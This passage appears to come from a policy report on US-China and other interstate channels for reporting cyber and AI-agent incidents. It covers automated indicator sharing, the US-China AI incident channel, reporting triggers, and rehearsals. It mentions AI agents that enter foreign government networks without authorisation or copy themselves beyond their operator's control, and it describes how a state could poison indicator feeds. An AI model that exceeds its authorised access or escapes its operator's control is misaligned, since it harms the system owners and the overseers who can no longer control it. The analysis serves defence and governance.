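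The EU's network of national response teams relies on law as well as personal ties. EU rules require important companies to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and require national teams to inform other member states that it affects. A separate network of crisis managers, EU-CyCLONe, connects the technical teams with political leaders. Twenty-four hours is far from machine speed, but the duty to report makes the network less dependent than AIS on one voluntary contributor. Its members also share courts and a parliament, which the United States and China don't.

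### Grizzly Steppe

On 29 December 2016 the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI published indicators from Grizzly Steppe, their name for a Russian hacking campaign linked to that year's election. President Obama expelled 35 Russian diplomats the same day. Burlington Electric, the city-owned power company in Burlington, Vermont, loaded the indicators into its scanning system and began searching for them that night, Archer News reported.

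The next morning an employee checked a Yahoo email account on an office laptop, and the scanner detected a connection to one of the listed addresses. The company isolated the laptop and told federal authorities, according to its general manager, Neale Lunderville, in Threatpost's *What Hack?*. By 8 p.m. the Washington Post was reporting that hackers had got into the American power grid through a Vermont utility. Vermont's governor publicly blamed Putin.

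None of this was true. Employees used the laptop for office work, not for running the grid, and Burlington Electric (2016) said there was no sign that anyone had compromised the grid or customers' data. According to Snopes, federal officials told the company that traffic to the same address had turned up elsewhere in the country and might be harmless. Fortune (2017) reported that investigators later found Neutrino, a common malicious program, on the laptop, but that it was probably unrelated to the Russian campaign. Officials had apparently tipped off the newspaper before the investigators knew what had happened.

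Patrick Miller, a security consultant, told Archer News that such indicators were like asking people to look for a man of a certain height in a blue hoodie. For example, suppose 3,000 power companies search their networks for an address that belongs to a popular email service, and Russian hackers are inside three of them. If the address appears in all three hacked networks and 10% of the others, the search produces about 303 matches, of which 1% are real. If the companies instead search for the fingerprint of a rare malicious file that is in all three hacked networks and falsely matches in only one clean network in 10,000, about 91% of the matches are real.

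The automatic part of this episode went fairly well. The scanner found what the government had asked companies to look for, and isolating one laptop did little harm. But people then treated a match with a Russian indicator as proof of a Russian attack. The timing made that mistake worse, because the United States had just punished Russia and might have expected retaliation. Faster sharing would have produced the same false match sooner, and perhaps at several utilities at once.

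### What a link between rivals could carry

A machine-speed version of the 2013 exchange of indicators between the United States and Russia would let software on each side process messages as they arrived. It could carry at least four kinds of message.

| Message | What the recipient's software could do at once | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Search its own logs and alert an engineer | The address may belong to a harmless service |
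| Stop request | Slow traffic from the named server for an hour | A rival could use it to silence a server it dislikes |
| Identifier of a state's own AI agent | Recognise the agent and notify the state that runs it | Someone could steal the agent's credentials |
| Normal-status signal | Show that a named system is working | A missing signal could mean an attack, a fault or a cut cable |

A state could make its agents identifiable by giving each one a secret cryptographic key to sign its connections and giving its rival the matching public keys in advance. OpenAI introduced similar signatures for its ChatGPT agent in 2025. If a signed agent accidentally entered a foreign hospital's network, the hospital's software could identify whom to contact within seconds. Such signatures would have helped to settle whose agents had tried to get into Canadian government websites. But no state would sign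 the agents it uses for spying, so a missing signature would not show whether an intruding agent belonged to that state.

A country could send a normal-status signal every ten minutes to show that its missile-warning network is working. If the power then failed at a nearby base, a rival would know that the country could still see incoming missiles and had less reason to panic. But a government might keep sending the signal after its radars had failed, to hide the weakness. And if a ship's anchor cut a cable and stopped the signal, both sides could be more frightened than if they had never had one. A missing signal should therefore lead to a telephone call and no automatic action.

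The link couldn't usefully carry a statement of intent, an apology or a threat. Software can send a code meaning "we did not order this", but it would be no more believable than any other denial. An apology matters because a person with authority accepts blame. A threat sent automatically could commit a government to an attack that its leaders hadn't chosen. The safest format would have no field for any of these and no free text, so that nobody could mistake a technical record for a political message.

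### Poisoned records and unwanted disclosures

A hostile government could send a warning that lists the addresses of its rival's own payment system or emergency call centre as malicious. If the rival's firewalls automatically blocked every listed address, they would cut off the service, as the attacker intended. The attacker might first send several hundred accurate indicators so that software that scores senders on their record would trust the false one.

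The usual protection is an allow list of addresses that the tools must never block. CISA had to improve the AIS allow list to keep known harmless addresses from reaching participants, according to HSToday. A recipient can also cap the number of new blocks per hour, make each block expire, and block only when a source other than the rival confirms the indicator. The last rule is the most reliable, but when an attack is new, the rival may be the only one to have seen it, so the recipient would be slowest to act on the warnings it most needs.

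Sending true indicators is also risky. If a rival plants ten slightly different test programs in the sender's networks and the fingerprints of four appear on the link within ten minutes, the rival learns which six the sender missed and how quickly it found the others. The sender could hide this by adding a random delay or sharing only indicators that security companies have already published. But a two-hour delay would make the link almost as slow as a cleared question, and published indicators are often old.

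These worries limit sharing even within one country. MeriTalk reported that the US Government Accountability Office found several barriers, including reluctance to share and concerns about classified data. One American agency withdrew nine million records from an American system on security grounds, and its staff would likely be at least as wary of a server in Moscow or Beijing.

### Feedback loops and overrides

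Automatic exchange can also produce false confirmation when every system works as designed. Suppose State A sends an indicator about a suspicious address to State B, which passes it to an ally, whose software sends it back to A. A's scoring system might count it as independent corroboration and begin to block the address. STIX gives each record an identifier and an author, so software can spot the copy, but only if everyone along the way keeps those fields.

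Blocking can also escalate. If A blocks 256 of B's addresses, B's software may classify the lost connections as an attack and block 512 of A's. If each response takes one minute and doubles the last, the 24th response would cover 4.3 billion addresses, the total number in IPv4, the older internet addressing system. Real defences are unlikely to follow such a crude rule, but the example shows how little time people would have to notice the escalation.

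Financial exchanges have dealt with a similar problem. On 6 May 2010, as automated trading drove American share prices down within minutes, a Chicago exchange's software paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised soon after trading resumed. A link between states could include a similar pause. For instance, after three automatic blocks against the other country in an hour, the software would add no more until engineers in both capitals had spoken.

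Someone also needs the authority to override the machines, and it should probably be the engineer on duty. A minister would take too long to reach and wouldn't know whether a blocked address belonged to a hospital. Each government could let any duty engineer suspend its own automatic blocks but require two people to extend a block. Neither government should be able to override the other's defences, since an attacker who captured that power could turn them off. The engineer's authority carries a similar risk, because an intruder with a stolen password could use it. Engineers who have seen hundreds of false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

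### Whether a fast link buys time for a slow one

Advocates of automatic sharing mainly cite its speed. Starks reported that 35 American business groups wrote to Congress on 1 November 2026, saying that AI systems can find and exploit software flaws "at machine speed" and that defenders have to share information as quickly. In 2003, the researchers who tracked the Slammer worm had concluded that only automatic defences could stop such a worm. Neither group proposed automatic sharing between rival states. The three American-Russian links of 2013 came closer to that, because they kept technical exchange separate from the slower political channels.

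The benefit of an automatic warning depends heavily on how fast the attack spreads. Suppose an automatic warning arrives after five minutes and a cleared question after two hours and 20 minutes. If the outbreak doubles every 37 minutes, as Code Red did, it is about one-thirteenth as large when the warning arrives as when the question does. If it doubles every two days, it is only about 3% smaller. Even a warning that arrives after five minutes would be too late to prevent most of the damage from a worm as fast as Slammer.

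Leaders gain time only if they believe the link has limited the damage. If an automatic warning helps engineers protect the remaining substations, the victim's leaders have less reason to fear a second blackout and can wait longer for an answer about the first. A false match like Burlington's would make them more afraid and leave them less time.

Luke Dembosky, the former American cyber attaché in Moscow, doubted that hotlines could work without some trust between the two countries. His objection applies even more strongly to a link that lets a rival's messages change a country's defences. Washington is unlikely to let Russian records reconfigure American firewalls. More likely, the records would arrive automatically and an engineer would approve each block.

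That precaution lets an outbreak grow less than it might seem. If approval takes 15 minutes, the block takes effect 20 minutes after the warning was written. An outbreak spreading like Code Red would then be about a third larger than with a fully automatic block, but still only about one-ninth as large as when the cleared question arrived.

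## Setting the reporting triggers and rehearsing the channel

A trigger is the agreed condition that obliges or permits a state to use a channel. Software on an automatic link sends a warning whenever its programmed conditions are met, but when people run the channel, someone has to decide that an incident is serious enough to call a rival about, possibly before the facts are clear. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not published a trigger for it.

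### The US-China channel for AI incidents

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. China's commerce ministry said the two sides also held their first AI dialogue during the talks (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

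Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last day, the White House announced the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Beijing released its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
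|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The difference in names probably doesn't matter much, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. But the two governments would need to agree on equivalent terms before a duty officer has to translate an urgent notice.

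Neither statement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what the two sides would tell each other. Bessent has since described the channel as a way for either government to quickly report a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The proposal he described in September depended instead on the threat to national security. An American agent that wandered into a Chinese statistics website might count under the later description but not the September one. A Chinese criminal's attack with an American model might threaten national security, but it is unclear which government would have to report it.

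Separately from the AI talks, the Chinese and US militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). If an AI agent got into a naval base's network, officials might not know whether to use the military line or the AI channel. Bessent and He, who handle economic policy, led the AI talks, and their staff may have little authority to find out what a military unit has done.

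### Whether the channel is working

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about their differences.

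Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump named super intelligence as an area for more cooperation. The account mentions neither the incident channel nor the military memorandum.

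Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both governments keep to this, someone will at least be able to take a call before a major attack. But the agreement, as Bessent described it, does not rule out smaller automated actions, including cyber operations that could start a crisis.

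No clear public evidence shows that the November session of the dialogue took place. EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no date for it by 17 November. A week later, the Chinese business outlet Caixin published Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, in which a photo caption still described the session as planned for November. The leaders may have treated their own conversation as the session, or officials may have met privately.

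Neither government has announced that the channel is operating. They have not said who staffs it, at what hours, how quickly the other side must reply or what happens after an alert. Governments have good reasons to keep telephone numbers and some procedures secret, but the companies that would have to report incidents to them need to know at least what triggers a report. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives them another chance to settle this.

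### Hopes and doubts about the channel

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises. He argued that the two countries don't need to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share some weaknesses. He wanted named contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents to help clarify facts and intentions early.

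George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, was also fairly positive, but thought substance would come only after the two sides had built trust. The two views are compatible if the channel starts with modest work. Washington and Beijing can agree on a form and test a telephone number while distrusting each other, but they would need more trust to believe a notice that an agent had acted without orders. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a similar start, with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

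Other analysts doubt that the governments will use the channel well. Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies told Lim and Kok that the mechanism was easily achievable, but that the real question was whether it would be used effectively. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, and Beijing refused a call after the 2023 balloon incident. Lim and Kok also point out that AI companies are not part of the arrangement, although they will often be the first to know about an incident.

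Christopher LaRoche, writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes the most specific objection. He argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack, EconoTimes reports. Sun Bingyan of the University of International Relations in Beijing raises much the same problem in ifeng's *围绕AI议题，中美后续沟通重点是什么？* (2026), saying the two sides must still sort out which problems are safety risks, which are regulatory matters, and which incidents they need to discuss promptly.

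Domestic politics may slow that work. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's foreign ministry welcomed the bilateral talks but wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Global Times, 2026, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*). A narrow trigger for emergencies should be acceptable to both countries, since it wouldn't restrict what their companies may build. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology want the two governments to talk regularly before a crisis forces them to (2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

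### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

The best-known international reporting trigger came from an accident that a government tried to keep quiet. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 01:23 on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, set off radiation alarms. The Swedes first looked for a leak in their own plant. After they realised that the wind had carried the material from the Soviet Union, Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow, who said they knew of no accident. Soviet television announced the accident at 9 p.m. that day, nearly 68 hours after the explosion.

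Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it entered into force in October. It applies when an accident has released or is likely to release radioactive material, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect radiological safety in another state. The state where the accident happened must then notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

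Several details would suit an AI agreement. The duty to notify covers private companies under a state's control as well as its own facilities. It begins when a harmful release is likely, so a government doesn't have to wait for victims. The first notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident, and further information follows as the government learns it. Each state must also name a contact who is available at all hours.

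The convention's main weakness is that the state where the accident happens judges whether the release could matter abroad. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. French scientists traced it to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals, but Russia denied that any of its facilities had had an accident. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to harm anyone, so even a government that knew the source could have argued that the convention didn't require it to notify its neighbours, although they would have wanted to know.

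A treaty also can't ensure that a government knows what its own officials are hiding. Early reports from Chernobyl to Moscow played down the damage. Had the convention been in force, the Soviet leadership would have had to notify other countries, but at first it would have sent them the same misleading information.

### Harm-based and automatic thresholds

The 1986 trigger is based on harm, so officials have to estimate what an accident has done or could do. An automatic threshold depends on a fact that somebody can check without judging its importance. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses both. Under its International Health Regulations, a country must report even one case of smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, a new type of human influenza or SARS. For most other events, officials answer four questions:

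- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment.

An official who reports a case of smallpox doesn't have to persuade a minister that it is serious. But an automatic list can include only dangers that its writers already know, and COVID-19 was not on it in December 2019. WHO's office in China noticed a public statement about a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December, asked the government about it the next day and received information on 3 January. The regulations let WHO ask a country about unofficial reports, which is a useful back-up when the country hasn't reported an event.

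AI laws also contain both kinds of threshold, though they mostly require companies to report to their own regulators. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks if training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models also report serious incidents. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury.

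| Rule | What triggers a report | Kind of trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 nuclear convention | A release that could matter for safety in another country | Harm | "Forthwith" |
| WHO list | One case of a listed disease | Automatic | 24 hours after assessment |
| WHO questions | Two yes answers out of four | Judgement under a fixed rule | 24 hours after assessment |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Automatic | Two weeks |
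| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, such as lasting disruption of infrastructure | Mostly harm | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident |
| California's law | Critical safety incidents | Mostly harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The EU's training threshold is easy to apply but is a poor guide to how serious a particular incident is. The laboratory worm that ran on a single graphics processor, for example, used a model far below the threshold. California's test depends on what happened in the incident, but it can exclude serious cases. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident because it killed and injured nobody, even though it caused a diplomatic dispute.

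The deadlines are also much too long for a crisis. If a company has 15 days to tell its government about an incident, and the government has promised to tell a rival within an hour of learning of it, the rival could hear two weeks late without anyone breaking a rule.

### How to write a trigger

The person applying a trigger needs to know which event counts, when the clock starts and how long the government has to report. None of this should depend on who ordered the attack, since that may take months to establish. Washington and Moscow recognised this in a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, in which each promised to notify the other at once of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create such a risk. Because the agreement covers "unexplained" incidents, a government can send a notice before it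 knows what happened.

A trigger for AI agents might read:

> Each government will notify the other within one hour if an AI agent run from its territory has, without its operator's authorisation, (a) entered a government network in the other country, or a system there that runs electricity, water, hospitals, payments or emergency calls, or (b) copied itself to a machine that its operator does not control. The hour starts when an agency or company has good reason to believe that either has happened, even if it is still investigating. A government that finds an unknown agent in its own systems may send a question over the same channel. A government that sends a notice or question is not admitting or alleging responsibility.

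Condition (a) requires no judgement except about authorisation. An engineer can tell whether the agent got into a hospital's network without estimating how many patients it put at risk. Condition (b) applies before any harm occurs, because an agent that copies itself may be impossible to recall later. The hour can start with a company only if domestic law requires companies to tell their government immediately.

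The words "without its operator's authorisation" create a loophole, because a government could keep quiet about an intrusion and later say it was authorised, or could falsely report an ordered intrusion as an accident. But without those words, both governments would be promising to report their own spying. Neither would keep that promise, so each would have reason to doubt the other's notices about real accidents. A narrower promise that both can keep is probably better.

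The victim's right to ask partly makes up for this. Asking is optional because a victim may want to watch a spy for a while before revealing that it has noticed.

### Trying triggers on past incidents

Officials can test a draft trigger by applying it to past incidents, as in the table, which uses two simple triggers. The first is met if an incident causes death, injury or the loss of an essential service. The second is met if an AI agent enters a system in another country without the owner's permission.

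| Incident | Harm trigger | Entry trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare portal, 2026 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI agents on a German programmers' wiki, 2026 | No | Yes |
| Attempts to enter Canadian government websites, 2026 | No | No, because they failed |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, 2026 | No | No, because both companies are American |
| GTG-1002's use of Claude, 2025 | No known case | Yes |
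| AI agents in Taiwan's government systems, 2026 | No known case | Yes, if the attackers were abroad |
| Artex breaches of American agencies, 2026 | Possibly, since farm payment applications went offline | Yes, if officials are right about China |
| CrowdStrike's faulty update, 2024 | Yes | No, because no AI agent was involved |

Only the CrowdStrike failure clearly meets the harm trigger, and it did not involve AI agents. Up to five of the eight cases meet the entry trigger. But three of those five were attacks directed by people, and a government behind such an attack would be unlikely to report it. Probably only the Medicare and wiki cases, which seem to have been accidents, would have led to a voluntary notice, while in the others the victim would have had to ask.

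The longer draft above would catch the Medicare breach only because it covers government networks. The portal just provides statistics, so it wouldn't count as an essential service. The draft misses the German wiki, but that case could reasonably go to a technical team instead of a ministry.

Cases that meet neither trigger are also informative. Failed attempts can reveal what an agent is looking for, and an agent that breaks into a company at home may go abroad next. The Hugging Face intrusion, which Lim and Kok report involved 700 OpenAI agents, prompted the OpenAI review that uncovered the Medicare breach. Response teams could exchange a weekly list of these cases without involving political officials.

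### Too many notices or too few

Suppose AI agents operated from one country enter a rival's systems without authorisation 1,000 times a year, and ten of these entries could lead to a crisis. The numbers in the table are assumptions.

| Trigger | Notices a year | Dangerous incidents reported | Share of notices that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised entry | 1,000 | 10 of 10 | 1% |
| Entry to a government network or essential service | 50 | 8 of 10 | 16% |
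| Death or serious injury | 2 | 2 of 10 | 100% |

In the earlier timetable, two well-prepared governments needed four hours to clear a question, send it, investigate and reply. At that rate, 1,000 notices a year would take 4,000 hours, or about 11 hours every day. Officials would start to skim them and might miss the one that mattered. A government could also hide an important notice among trivial ones and later say truthfully that it had given notice.

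With the highest threshold, the line would be silent for months at a time. The American-Russian cyber link set up in 2013 carried no real message until 2016. The people at each end might change jobs without ever having handled a real message, and equipment could fail unnoticed. The first call would also be frightening, because everyone would know the line was only for disasters.

The middle trigger produces about one notice a week, enough to keep people in practice. It misses two dangerous incidents, which is a reason to let officials also report incidents below the threshold that worry them. The two governments could review the trigger every six months and compare what they reported with what they later learned.

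### Rehearsing the channel

The simplest rehearsal is a contact check, such as the emailed pings for the UN directory. But a high response rate measures only whether the first person in the chain replies. If a message has to pass through a contact, a ministry and an AI company, and each passes it on in time in 80% of cases, it gets through all three in time in only about 51% of cases.

The next step is to send an invented incident through the whole chain and time each part. The UN directory's first simulation exercise, in March 2025, gave contacts some practice at this. Nuclear agencies have done it for much longer. The IAEA checks whether national contacts are available at any hour, and every three to five years it runs a full exercise. The June 2025 exercise simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă power plant over 36 hours. More than 75 countries exchanged information and decided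 how to protect the public as the accident developed. An exercise that long is more likely than an email check to expose problems caused by tired staff, shift changes and contradictory updates.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two table-top exercises on AI security incidents in 2024, in which people talked through a scenario instead of operating equipment. In the first, in June, more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours working through an attack on a system that used AI. The second, in September, concerned the financial sector. The agency used the exercises to write a playbook, published in January 2025, with a checklist of what companies should include when they share information about an incident. The checklist is useful because a company in the middle of an emergency is likely to forget something.

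These exercises involved partners who wanted to help each other, so, like RAND's 2025 wargame, they can't show whether a rival would answer. A joint American and Chinese exercise could begin with the power failure in the earlier example and give each team different facts. The Chinese team might learn from a laboratory that its AI agent had escaped, while the American team saw only an intrusion from a Chinese address. Halfway through, the organisers could reveal that the first notice was wrong, so that both teams must practise sending and accepting a correction.

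A real rival would have reasons to hold back, since each team would learn how quickly the other can investigate and which officials have to approve a message. The teams might also act more cooperatively than their governments would in a crisis. Retired officials and academics could play first because they would reveal less, but they have less influence on what serving officials would do.

Exercises can cause false alarms too. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live computers of the American missile-warning system, which then showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. Two governments that rehearse on a crisis line should therefore mark every practice message, agree on the exercise times beforehand and choose a word that either can use to stop the exercise if a real incident begins.

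### Tests before a crisis

Neither Washington nor Beijing has published anything to show that their AI channel would pass these tests:

1. Officials from each country, working separately, apply the trigger to the same ten past incidents and agree on at least nine.
2. A person with authority to wake senior officials acknowledges an unannounced test message within 15 minutes, at night and on a public holiday.
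3. Each government can reach an engineer at any of its large AI companies within an hour and ask for an agent to be stopped.
4. Both sides use the same form in two languages, with agreed meanings for words such as "likely" and "confirmed".
5. The channel has carried at least one routine message in the past month.
6. In an exercise within the past year, both governments handled a notice that was incomplete and a later message that corrected it.
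7. A second route works when engineers switch off the first.
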